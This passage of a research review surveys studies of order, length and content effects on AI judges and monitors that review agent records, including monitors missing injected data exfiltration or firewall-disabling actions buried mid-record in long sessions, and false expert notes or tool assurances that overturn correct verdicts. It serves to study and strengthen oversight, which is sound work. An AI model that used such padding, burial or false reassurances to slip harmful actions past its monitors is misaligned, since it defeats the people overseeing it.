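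According to a separate theorem, an anchor placed before a question must have some influence on the answer, because the model attends to it at least a little. The same reasoning applies to any text before the verdict, including the last line of a record. Wu and colleagues roughly estimate this influence at 3.2 nats or more (a nat is a unit of information). That can't be right for a yes-or-no verdict, which carries at most 0.69 nats. The theorems describe an asymmetry in processing, but experiments are needed to show whether it biases a reviewer toward the opening of a record.

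Their experiment with models is more useful. In 200 trials per model, they gave 12 models numerical questions, such as the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica, along with an implausible number as an anchor. The anchor appeared in one of eight sentence positions, and background sentences filled the others. Anchoring weakened as the anchor appeared later, roughly following an exponential curve that explained 89% of the variation. Among the six models with published overall rates, anchoring ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Large to 51.2% for Llama-3-70B.

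This is evidence of primacy in a judgment, because the anchor moved while the question stayed the same. But eight sentences are far shorter than a long agent record, and guessing a temperature is different from reaching a verdict when the record contains the evidence needed to decide. The models were also from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 generation, which developers have since replaced several times.

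Wu and colleagues also tested people, but found less support for the theory than they suggest. Among 289 participants, an anchor had more effect when it came before the background information than when it came after. They report a standardised effect of 0.52, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but their means and standard deviations imply about 0.79, which is above that range. In a second study, memory load strengthened primacy, whereas Rottman and Zhang say that load pushes people toward recency in causal judgments.

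### Moving evidence within a single judgment

More recent work has varied the position of real evidence instead of irrelevant numbers. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models summaries of biological experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. To test for order effects, they placed one strong supporting result at four different positions among ten results. They compared the probability the model gave when this result came first with the average probability it gave when the result came later.

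The largest primacy effect among the models Igoe and colleagues trained was 1.01 decibans (a unit of log-odds), which would raise a belief of 50% to about 56%. It occurred in a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that outputs a probability directly, without writing any text first. Reasoning in text before answering reduced the effect by about half a deciban, both in the original Qwen3 and in a version they had trained. A reviewer that has to explain its reasoning before giving a score might therefore show less primacy than one that gives only a number.

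The Asch-style tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave less consistent results. When the models rated candidates one at a time, all three leaned toward recency, but GPT-4o gave both versions of a candidate's description the same score in 67.5% of pairs, and Claude did so in 77.5%. *On Psychology of AI* also reports a test in which the models saw both versions together and had to choose whom to interview. GPT-4o now preferred the candidate whose positive traits came first, by 65.5% to 31%. Gemini split evenly. Claude refused to choose in all 200 trials, usually pointing out, correctly, that the candidates had the same traits in a different order.

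GPT-4o showed primacy in one task and recency in the other, though both tasks used the same trait lists and were run on the same day in January 2025. The order of the candidates in the prompt was random, so a preference for the first candidate can't explain the difference. The format of the question seems to have changed whether the start or the end of a description counted for more.

Other experiments also disagree about the direction of the order effect. In *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), swapping the order of a correct text and a conflicting one changed models' judgments in no consistent direction, by −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points across six combinations. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* found that the first search result often swayed agents that were still looking for evidence, but it detected no such effect in nine of ten models that received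 all the evidence documents in full at the start.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether the position of earlier verdicts matters in a longer input. After a conversation containing 50 verdicts on other code, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged whether a piece of code was ready for production. Five of the 50 verdicts leaned toward "no", and the other 45 were evenly balanced. Compared with a fresh conversation, the average probability of a "no" changed by 36 percentage points when the five were at the start, 39 when they were at the end and 38 when they were spread throughout. Temkit concludes that position does not matter.

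That conclusion is weaker than it looks. After 50 evenly balanced verdicts, the same probability changed by 30 points in GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 in Llama, an average of about 38. The five lopsided verdicts may have added nothing to this change in any position, in which case the experiment couldn't have detected primacy. The order test described earlier includes a version with neutral filler in both slots for this reason. Temkit's conversation was also a history of other verdicts, whereas the opening of an agent record is part of what the reviewer has to judge.

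### Preferring the first of two options

Most of the evidence on order effects in AI judges concerns a preference for the first of two options. This is different from early evidence changing how a judge interprets later evidence. A judge that can't separate two candidates may simply choose by position, without reading the second any differently because of the first.

The position a model prefers also depends on how good the options are. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between résumés of similar quality, and between paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to choose the first option when the options were good and the second when they were poor. They switched at different levels of quality. For résumés, Llama favoured the first in the top two of four quality tiers, while GPT-4o-mini did so only in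 the top one. With three options, GPT-4o-mini and Claude sometimes favoured the middle one.

Yin and colleagues distinguish harmless tie-breaking from distortion of a preference. Suppose a model values one option at 5 and another at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. With sampling randomness turned off, the model always picks whichever option comes first, so it looks indifferent. If the experimenter adds randomness and samples many times in both orders, the model picks the 5.1 option more often, which reveals its preference. In the colour task, this method found a significant hidden preference in eight of twelve combinations of model and quality tier, so being listed first can override a preference as well as break a tie.

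Newer judges still depend on order in close comparisons. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare similar-length summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries changed the choice in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

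The direction of the bias depended on where the article was placed, which a general preference for whatever comes first can't explain. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary when the article came after the summaries, and overwhelmingly favoured the first when the article came before them. Across four judges and two layouts, the summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of eight cases.

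The way researchers read a judge's answer can also inflate swap rates. To save money, some testing software reads only the probabilities for the answer's first token instead of having the judge write its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 comparisons in which the judge would not have opened with a verdict. The choice flipped with order in 89.7% of them when read from the first token, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer. Swap rates from studies that use different methods are therefore hard to compare.

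### Order effects in reviews of agents' work

Nobody appears to have run the order test on long agent records, but some work on reviewing agents comes closer to it than trait lists or summaries do. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, gave seven judges the evidence about 98 proposed agent actions in several orders. Six judges changed their decision at least once on 17% to 91% of the proposals, depending on the judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable, did so on 7%. Repeating the same order rarely changed a decision, so randomness in the judges' answers explains little of this. Order can therefore matter a great deal, but because the orders were random, the experiment doesn't show whether early or late evidence had more influence.

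Brown and colleagues found that judges gave more weight to instructions and task framing than to a line they came across while inspecting the record. The instructions often come first, but they also have more authority than a line in a log, so we can't tell from this result whether position or source made the difference.

Studies that ask a reviewer to locate a fault have produced conflicting results. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a GPT-4o judge had to name the decisive step in failed customer-service runs. In runs of at least six steps, it chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, although the labelled step usually came near the end. Much of this apparent primacy probably comes from the definition of "decisive", because the judge was looking for an early root cause while the label marked the point where the agent gave up. Changing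 the prompt for an open judge model moved its average predicted position from 14% to 54% of the way through the run in one set of runs, and from 28% to 73% in another.

*TrajAudit* (2026), a system that diagnoses failures in coding agents, tends to err towards later steps instead. When it picked the wrong step, the step was too late in 81% of cases, by an average of 14.5 steps. Its accuracy was 19% to 26% for errors in the first fifth of a record, compared with 54% to 57% for those around the middle. Early planning mistakes often had no visible effect until much later, so the system tended to pick the step where the damage became obvious.

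Some of this disagreement comes from the tasks themselves. Most wrong answers will be too early if the correct step is near the end, and too late if it is near the start. Locating a fault is also a different task from deciding whether there was one, since a reviewer could blame the wrong step and still give the right verdict.

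## The case that length and mid-record placement matter more

The opening of a long record may have nothing to do with why a reviewer clears it despite a harmful command near the end. On the rival view, the reviewer either missed the command among thousands of other lines or gave it too little weight because there was so much else to consider. Both are forms of dilution, in which the amount of surrounding material causes the error, whatever that material suggests about the agent. If dilution is the full explanation, a long stretch of irrelevant text should impair a reviewer's judgment about as much as an equally long stretch of careful work by the agent.

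### Lost in the middle

The view grew out of a result known as "lost in the middle". Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models used information less accurately when it was in the middle of the input than when it was near the beginning or end. Their inputs had at most about 6,000 tokens. Later studies had conflicting results, and one with inputs of about 100,000 tokens did not confirm the pattern.

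Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They propose measuring input length as a share of the model's context window (the longest input it can take) instead of in tokens. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Each input contained a short passage the model needed to answer a true-or-false question, such as whether one person is younger than another. They put the passage at the start, middle or end and added irrelevant text until the input filled between 6% and 100% of the window.

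The lost-in-the-middle pattern was strongest when the input filled no more than half of the context window. With longer inputs, the advantage of putting the relevant passage at the start fell steeply, leaving accuracy no higher than with the passage in the middle. Accuracy with the passage at the end held up. On reasoning questions that filled its whole window, Llama 3 70B did best with the passage at the end and worst with it at the start.

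Early text had an advantage in these tests, but the advantage disappeared in the longest inputs, which are the ones most like long agent records. This counts against the anchoring view but doesn't refute it, because each input had only one relevant passage. The experiment therefore measured whether a model could use that passage, not whether the passage would outweigh conflicting evidence elsewhere. It's also unclear how far the halfway mark of the context window carries over to newer models. A 500,000-token record would reach that mark exactly in a model with a million-token window, but the largest window in the study was about an eighth as large.

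Veseli and colleagues also looked at why position mattered. They paired each reasoning question with a retrieval question about a fact stated outright in the passage. When a model got the retrieval question right, it answered 72% to 82% of the reasoning questions correctly, depending on the model. When it got the retrieval question wrong, it answered only 35% to 52% correctly. Position made much less difference when the model had retrieved the fact, and for some models almost none. This suggests that position mostly affects whether a model finds the evidence, and has less effect on what it concludes from evidence it has found. This is consistent with the dilution view, in which position affects whether a reviewer finds the evidence, although answering true-or-false questions is very different from judging an agent's conduct.

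### Length without a persuasive opening

Other experiments show that length can hurt performance even when nothing in the input could sway a judgment. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the AI retrieval company Chroma, tested whether 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, could find a fact in a collection of essays or scientific papers. Performance fell as the amount of irrelevant text grew, even though the fact and the question stayed the same. Performance did not differ notably across the 11 positions where the fact could appear. Early placement helped only in a separate task, in which models copied a long series of repeated words with one odd word in it.

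Performance in the search task fell faster with length when the fact was less similar in meaning to the question. That is a bad sign for reviewers, since a line that disables a security setting may have little in common with a question about harmful behaviour. Letting models reason before answering helped but did not remove the effect of length. In a test on chat histories, models still did worse with the full history of about 113,000 tokens than with only the roughly 300 relevant tokens.

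A stricter test uses padding with no content. According to a reference page also titled *Context Rot*, Du and colleagues (2025) found that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even though the models could retrieve everything relevant. Performance still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with whitespace. Whitespace contains nothing for a model to anchor on, so anchoring does not explain this result. The result also complicates the account from Veseli and colleagues, because the models had trouble using evidence they could find.

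The effect of length varies a lot between models, however. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had seven monitors compare two runs of the same request, using a rule they were given, to decide whether an online service had leaked one customer's data to another. Xu lengthened the synthetic records from 2 to 64 turns with filler unrelated to the leak and kept the relevant value at the midpoint. Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five monitors held steady or gained up to 9. The two that lost accuracy had been nearly perfect on short records, so their short-record scores did not predict the drop. These are older models and 64 turns is not very long, but the result is a good reason not to assume that longer records make every reviewer less accurate.

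### Monitors on long coding sessions

Coding agents' records often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely go beyond 100,000. In May 2026, Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at much greater lengths. They built two test sets:

- For the needle set, they added a harmful action to one tool call in an ordinary session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The action either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. Monitors detect these actions easily in short records.
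- The padded set uses records from MonitorBench in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. Martin and Roger joined these to ordinary Claude Code sessions, which came either before the MonitorBench record or on both sides of it. The harmful behaviour in this set is subtler.

The prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to monitor records after the fact. It required a true-or-false verdict on the first line of the response, so only models with a separate reasoning phase could think before answering.

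On the padded set, the monitors missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity as when they saw the MonitorBench record alone. A thirtyfold rise is possible only if a monitor originally missed no more than about 3% of harmful actions, so the highest figure must come from a monitor that was very good on short records. The obvious actions in the needle set also became much harder to detect in long records, and none of the three monitors caught all of them.

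Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model to keep false alarms on clean records below 2%, but they did not measure the rate precisely, so it is unclear whether the monitors became less sensitive in long records or just flagged less readily. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of faults in short records with 2% false alarms, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7. If it catches only 50% in long records, still with 2% false alarms, d′ has fallen to about 2.1. But if false alarms have also fallen, to 0.01%, d′ is unchanged and the monitor's threshold for flagging is much higher. Both cases fit the 2% limit. Such a large rise in the threshold seems unlikely, so the monitors probably did lose some sensitivity, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

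Position mattered as well as length. When Martin and Roger placed the needle action at different points in a long record, monitors had the most trouble catching it in the middle, especially without extended reasoning. With ordinary sessions before and after a MonitorBench record, the catch rate of a monitor without extended reasoning fell as low as 5%. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also caught fewer of these actions, but its catch rate fell much less.

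More reasoning usually raised the catch rate, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the ordinary activity came before the MonitorBench record, and Opus 4.6 did not use its larger budget. In *PreAct-Bench*, a different task in which monitors try to predict misconduct, turning reasoning on made them worse. One type of error in the Qwen3 models' reasoning was to treat formal, authoritative procedures as trustworthy and overlook the malicious intent behind them. In that case the record's content misled the monitor, which is a different problem from missing something in a long input.

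### Finding the first error in longer records

Studies of fault location also find that reviewers do worse on longer records. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 20 models label each step in 1,000 agent records as correct, neutral or wrong, then compared the results with human experts' labels. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, identified the first wrong step (or correctly found none) in 65.8% of records. On the longest quarter of records from each source, first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash's performance held relatively steady with reasoning on but dropped substantially with it off, which fits most of what Martin and Roger found.

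The records in this study averaged only about 8.5 agent steps, so even the longest quarter were far shorter than an 800,000-token session. Failed runs were also longer than successful ones in three of the four sources, so the longest records from those sources probably contained more faults. Models tended to label too many steps as correct, which would make them do worse on records with more faults. Some of the drop could therefore come from those extra faults rather than from length.

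*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on longer records of 20 to 200 steps. The best judge found the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell further as records got longer. Judges were better at telling whether a run had failed at all, although each either flagged too many good runs or missed real failures. A reviewer can flag a record without locating the first mistake, so the results on locating mistakes probably overstate how much length harms verdicts.

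Finding the exact step where a record went wrong also gets harder with length simply because there are more steps to choose from. The failure-tracing method in *DeFA* (2026), run with GLM-5.2, picked the right step in 45.8% of records with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. A reviewer guessing at random would also do worse on the longer group. Longer records also contain more minor mistakes that a reviewer could confuse with the critical one. In a sample of 50 failed records, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) counted 381 local errors, or 7.6 per record, although each record had only one critical error, and the number of local errors rose with length. These extra candidates would make the task harder even for a reviewer that read every line equally well.

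### Telling dilution from anchoring

Martin and Roger's 800,000-token result is the most striking evidence that reviewers do worse on long records, but it can't show whether dilution or anchoring is responsible. The added work made the record longer, pushed the evidence deeper into it and gave it a long innocent opening, all at once. If first impressions sway reviewers, that opening alone would be expected to cause more misses.

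Their position results are more informative, because monitors did worst on actions in the middle of a record. If the opening were the main problem, they should have done at least as badly on actions at the end, which come after more ordinary work. The monitors could also identify the needle actions when the record stopped immediately afterwards, even though the opening was the same. For obvious actions, then, dilution looks like the better explanation.

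Either first impressions or dilution could explain why monitors missed more of the subtler MonitorBench actions after a long innocent opening, even with no padding afterwards. Asch's account of first impressions fits this result, because an opening should have most influence on ambiguous evidence. But Chroma found that length hurt performance more on less obvious matches in a task with no opening impression to form, which supports dilution. The padding also came from separate sessions, so a monitor might treat it as unrelated to what follows, much as Asch's students had trouble forming a single impression from traits they had first heard as descriptions of two people. If so, the experiment would understate the influence of an opening that belongs to the same task as the harmful action.

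Separating the two explanations requires comparisons in which length stays constant:

| Comparison | What changes | If anchoring is responsible | If dilution is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short record against the same record after long ordinary work | Opening, length and depth of evidence | Fewer catches in the long record | Fewer catches in the long record |
| Long ordinary work against blank text of equal length | Content of the opening | Fewer catches after ordinary work | Similar catches |
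| Careful early work against careless but harmless early work of equal length | Impression of the agent | Fewer catches after careful work | Similar catches |
| Evidence in the middle against evidence at the end | Position of the evidence | No improvement at the end | More catches at the end |

The comparison with blank text is the easiest to run, but ordinary agent work resembles the decisive evidence much more than blank text does, so it could hide that evidence better even without giving a favourable impression of the agent. Comparing careful with careless work avoids this problem because both openings look like agent logs and only the careful one reflects well on the agent. If catch rates hardly differ, the impression the opening gives matters little at that length. If they do differ, the order test can show whether the same material would have had as much influence at the end.

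Each version also needs matching clean records of the same length. Mohammadi's judge, given only the request and the reply, flagged 34% to 76% of runs with four types of fault it could not see, and flagged the matching clean runs at exactly the same rates. A reviewer could similarly appear to detect faults in long records if length made it more likely to flag any record.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Martin and Roger's experiment on the models that have since replaced the ones they used. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so developers can't generally assume that rates measured on one agent will hold for another. The planned next step is to test this on real agent evaluations, starting with a preregistered experiment on record length.

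## The case that what a claim says matters more than where it stands

An AI reviewer's prompt often includes more than the agent record, such as a comment from a person who looked at the run earlier, a label from a cheaper model that screened it, or a list of faults to look for. The agent's own messages also contain claims, for example that all the tests passed. On the third view, such claims sway the verdict mainly through their content and apparent source. If so, a reviewer that clears a faulty record after a reassuring opening does so because it believed a claim in that opening, and it would have believed the same claim near the end.

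Several experiments support this view by changing one sentence while keeping the material under review the same. Few also varied the sentence's position, so the evidence that content matters is much stronger than the evidence that content matters more than position.

### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues ran the most direct test on agent records. Their records came from five sets of tasks: database changes, file organisation, web research, command-line work and repairs to real software. An automatic check, independent of the judge, determined whether the agent had succeeded at each task.

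Each judge first reviewed a record three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then reviewed the record three more times with a one-sentence note in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its input. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the result. It always contradicted the judge's majority verdict, so it was false whenever the judge had been right. The main measure is the share of correct majority verdicts that became wrong when the note was added.

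| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Range across task sets | Accuracy with the note wherever it was false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 36–48% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 6–48% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 12–77% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 3–27% | 66.8% |

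The headline figure of 40% is the average for Opus 4.7 with each task set weighted equally. Some individual task sets had higher figures, but the 77% for Qwen is based on only 47 verdicts.

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it, so accuracy on clean inputs is a poor guide to how easily the note changes a judge's verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 looks much more robust, possibly in part because it favoured its own work. It had produced the records for the command-line and software tasks, which make up well over half of the total. On the other three task sets, the note overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Opus.

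A hedged note from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run overturned 8% of correct verdicts across all judges, compared with 26% for the expert's note. Some of that 8% could be ordinary variation between reviews, since the study reports no comparison of two sets of reviews without a note.

### Wording, source, confidence and direction

To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine error types, and asked which types each run contained. A note then said that the run had these errors. The score is the share of the remaining error types that the judge marked only after seeing the note:

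(types marked with the note − types marked without it) / (all types − types marked without it)

A judge that marks two of seven types without the note and four with it would score 2/5, or 40%. The note stayed in the system prompt throughout.

| Feature | Score for each version |
| --- | --- |
| What the note does | Asserts that the errors are present: 65%. Asks the judge to check for them: 22% |
| Who it comes from | Domain expert: 80%. Reviewer: 69%. No named source: 62%. Automated checker: 54%. Earlier AI judge: 38% |
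| How confident it is | "Definitely": 62%. "Likely": 41%. "Appears": 35%. "Might": 22% |

These differences are the best evidence for the third view. The position was the same in every version and the length nearly the same, so neither anchoring on whatever comes first nor dilution can explain the differences. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler of equal length, so the judge was responding to the assertion rather than to the mere sign that someone had looked at the run before.

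However, the score does not measure the judge's mistakes. All the runs had failed, and nobody had established which error types each one contained, so some of the extra marks may have been correct. The test also covers only one judge.

The study again used pass-or-fail verdicts to measure the effect of a note's direction. A note saying that the agent had failed usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than one saying it had succeeded. On the database tasks, the unfavourable note overturned 61% of correct passes and the favourable one 34% of correct fails. The gap went the same way for file organisation (50% against 18%), web research (53% against 14%) and command-line work (28% against 5%). It reversed only for software repairs (21% against 36%). Brown and colleagues suggest that passing tests in those records made it harder to persuade a judge that the agent had failed.

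The smaller numbers are the relevant ones for a developer worried about missed faults. They show that a favourable note made judges pass between 5% and 36% of the failed runs they would otherwise have caught.

### What the judges did with the evidence

Having tools did not protect the judges, and often they had already found the evidence they needed. Brown and colleagues compared each overturned verdict with the same judge's review of the same record without the note, and sorted the failures into three kinds:

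- In over-trust, the judge investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, then changes its verdict to match the note. One judge confirmed that a database migration had copied all 200 rows correctly, then failed the run with the words "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence".
- In hallucination, the judge invents a fact or a requirement that supports the note. A judge that had found nine files in the right folders decided that the real check must concern a different directory, and failed the run.
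- In under-investigation, the judge stops too soon. One agent had analysed a 12-row table of its own making instead of a database of about 300,000 employees. Without the note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. After a note said the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never counted those rows, and gave 95%.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes by Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by the Opus judge (the paper gives its version as 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others). The two open models had a more even mix. Three AI models classified the changes by majority vote, but they weren't very reliable. Three people independently labelled 97 of the cases and found more over-trust than the models had (73%) and much less hallucination (9%, compared with the models' 27%).

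Over-trust may not be a bias, because a confident expert's opinion is evidence and the judge had no way of knowing that this expert did not exist. Giving the note some weight would be sensible when the record is unclear, but it is harder to defend when the judge has counted the rows itself and the note gives no reason for disagreeing. The study can't show how much deference would have been right, because the judges weren't told how reliable such notes usually are.

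The more turns the Claude judges spent investigating, the more often the note overturned their correct verdicts, while the two open models showed the reverse. But the judges chose how many turns to take, so difficult records may have caused both the longer investigations and the changed verdicts.

### Warnings and extra checks

Brown and colleagues tried four ways of protecting Sonnet 4.6 from the note. One was a line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. Another made it cite specific evidence for every requirement. A third gave it a page of judging advice distilled from its own past reviews. The last added a second pass that overturned a "fail" verdict if the judge had cited no specific failure.

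A note that contradicts a judge can also correct a mistake, and without protection such notes corrected 30% of wrong verdicts. Across all four judges, about a third of such corrections came from a useful new check prompted by the note. The protections reduced these corrections as well as the damage. The last column below estimates the net effect on accuracy, assuming the judge is right about 75% of the time without a note and the note always contradicts the judge.

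| Protection | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 30% | −6 points |
| Warning line | 5% | 12% | −1 point |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% | −7 points |
| Judging advice | 8% | 13% | −3 points |
| Second pass on "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | −5 points |

(The paper doesn't explain why the starting rate here is 18%, when its full counts give 11% for the same judge.)

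Brown and colleagues stress that the warning removed a larger share of the corrections than they would like. On these numbers, the warning is still clearly the best of the four, because correct verdicts are about three times as common as wrong ones. It would look worse if real notes were usually right when they disagreed with the judge. Its writers also knew what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against a kind they didn't expect.

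### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

To save money, developers sometimes have a judge work through many items in a single conversation, where it can see its earlier verdicts. Temkit tested whether those verdicts affect later ones by asking 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each question came either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The experiment used 84,088 calls between March and May 2026, and the models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open ones.

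Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points toward the earlier verdicts. In 15.3% of comparisons, the majority answer differed from the one given in a fresh conversation. The shift was about as large after 5 turns as after 50, which fits poorly with the dilution view. It was roughly three times as large for items where the model's answers had varied most in fresh conversations as for items where it had always given the same answer.

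The direction of the shift is uncertain. Temkit's score is the change in the probability of a target answer. The target is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two histories, so a positive score after a lopsided history means the model moved toward the earlier verdicts.

| Earlier verdicts | Average score | What the formula implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "Yes" became 11 points more likely |
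| Half and half | −0.101 | "Yes" became 10 points more likely |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" became 5 points more likely |

By this formula, every kind of history made the models answer "yes" more often, and a run of "no" verdicts did so the most. The abstract describes the opposite effect for "no" histories, but the paper's worked examples and a separate test of token probabilities agree with the formula. The five-point average also combines scores for opposite answers, which partly cancel out. When every score is measured as a change in the probability of "yes", the average shift is about nine points.

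If the formula is right, the study is not evidence that verdicts drift toward earlier verdicts, but it supports the third view in a different way. Scores seem to depend on whether the earlier turns contain judgments at all. The average score was −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama 3.2 3B after 50 balanced code reviews, but only −0.05 and −0.18 after 50 trivia questions. The number of turns was the same, although the trivia presumably had fewer words. Because balanced verdicts have this effect, Temkit's position test, described earlier, can't show whether early verdicts matter more than late ones.

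### Earlier scores for the same work

A judge may also see an earlier score for the answer it is reviewing, for example when an agent resubmits a revised version. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt gave no history, another labeled the text a revision, and a third added an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

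Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the full history than with none. Scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. Pass rates fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

Anchoring in the strict sense would mean that a previous score of 1 pulls the new score down further than a previous score of 3.9. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the exact value of the earlier score hardly mattered. On a summary, its new score rose by 0.27 for every extra point in the old one. So the judge sometimes followed the number, and sometimes seems to have responded only to the fact that the text had failed before. No judge saw a passing score, so these results don't show whether a high one would raise ratings.

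The industry test in the same study is closer to monitoring. It used 441 marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from their stated purpose, or prohibited. A small model had misclassified about half of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it reviewed the messages without seeing the small model's labels, but only 11.3% when it could see them. The researchers also attached wrong labels to messages that the small model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had got right without one.

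Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies, both only on GPT-4.1. The first, a warning to disregard earlier scores and labels, worked on the messages with wrong labels attached, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. It did not prevent the drop in the summary's score, which was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it, although the size of the drop no longer depended on the earlier score. The second, asking for step-by-step reasoning, made the drop on the summary worse (0.63 points) and gave no clear benefit on the messages. The researchers conclude that leaving irrelevant scores out of the prompt is the most direct safeguard.

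A warning similar to the one that helped Sonnet 4.6 resist an expert's note helped GPT-4.1 on one task but not on another. Developers would therefore have to test such a warning on their own reviewer and records before relying on it.

### Reports from analysis tools

Much of the text in an agent record comes from tools, and a reviewer has to decide how far to trust it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this with static analysis, which checks code for faults without running it. They gave AI reviewers C or C++ functions that contained a known security flaw, along with the developers' fixed versions. The code came with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, some were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The reviewer could detect either kind of false note by reading the function.

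False assurances lowered one DeepSeek model's catch rate to 64%, from 75% with true notes about the same operations. In a follow-up on seven other models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, they significantly lowered the catch rate of four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms, by contrast, did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model set-ups. They helped the DeepSeek model, which correctly cleared 79% of fixed functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% after true notes.

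A model that flags nearly everything has little room to move further in that direction, so Liu and Gao also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for flawed functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for fixed functions

If notes only changed a model's general readiness to flag, the two shifts should be similar. In the seven follow-up models, the average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06, so false alarms tended to backfire. The difference between the shifts averaged 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

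The models' answers suggest why. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. After an alarm, it looked for the supposedly missing check and usually found it, while an assurance gave it a reason to look elsewhere. When asked in a separate call to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could evidently recognize most false assurances, but often didn't check them unless asked.

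This seems to conflict with the expert-note study, where unfavourable notes usually did more harm. A likely reason is that the judge could disprove the false alarms more easily. They were about a particular operation in a short function, whereas the expert's note was only a general claim that the agent had left some requirements unmet. A judge looking for a shortcoming in a long record can nearly always find something debatable. If so, whether a reviewer can check a claim matters as much as whether the claim is favourable.

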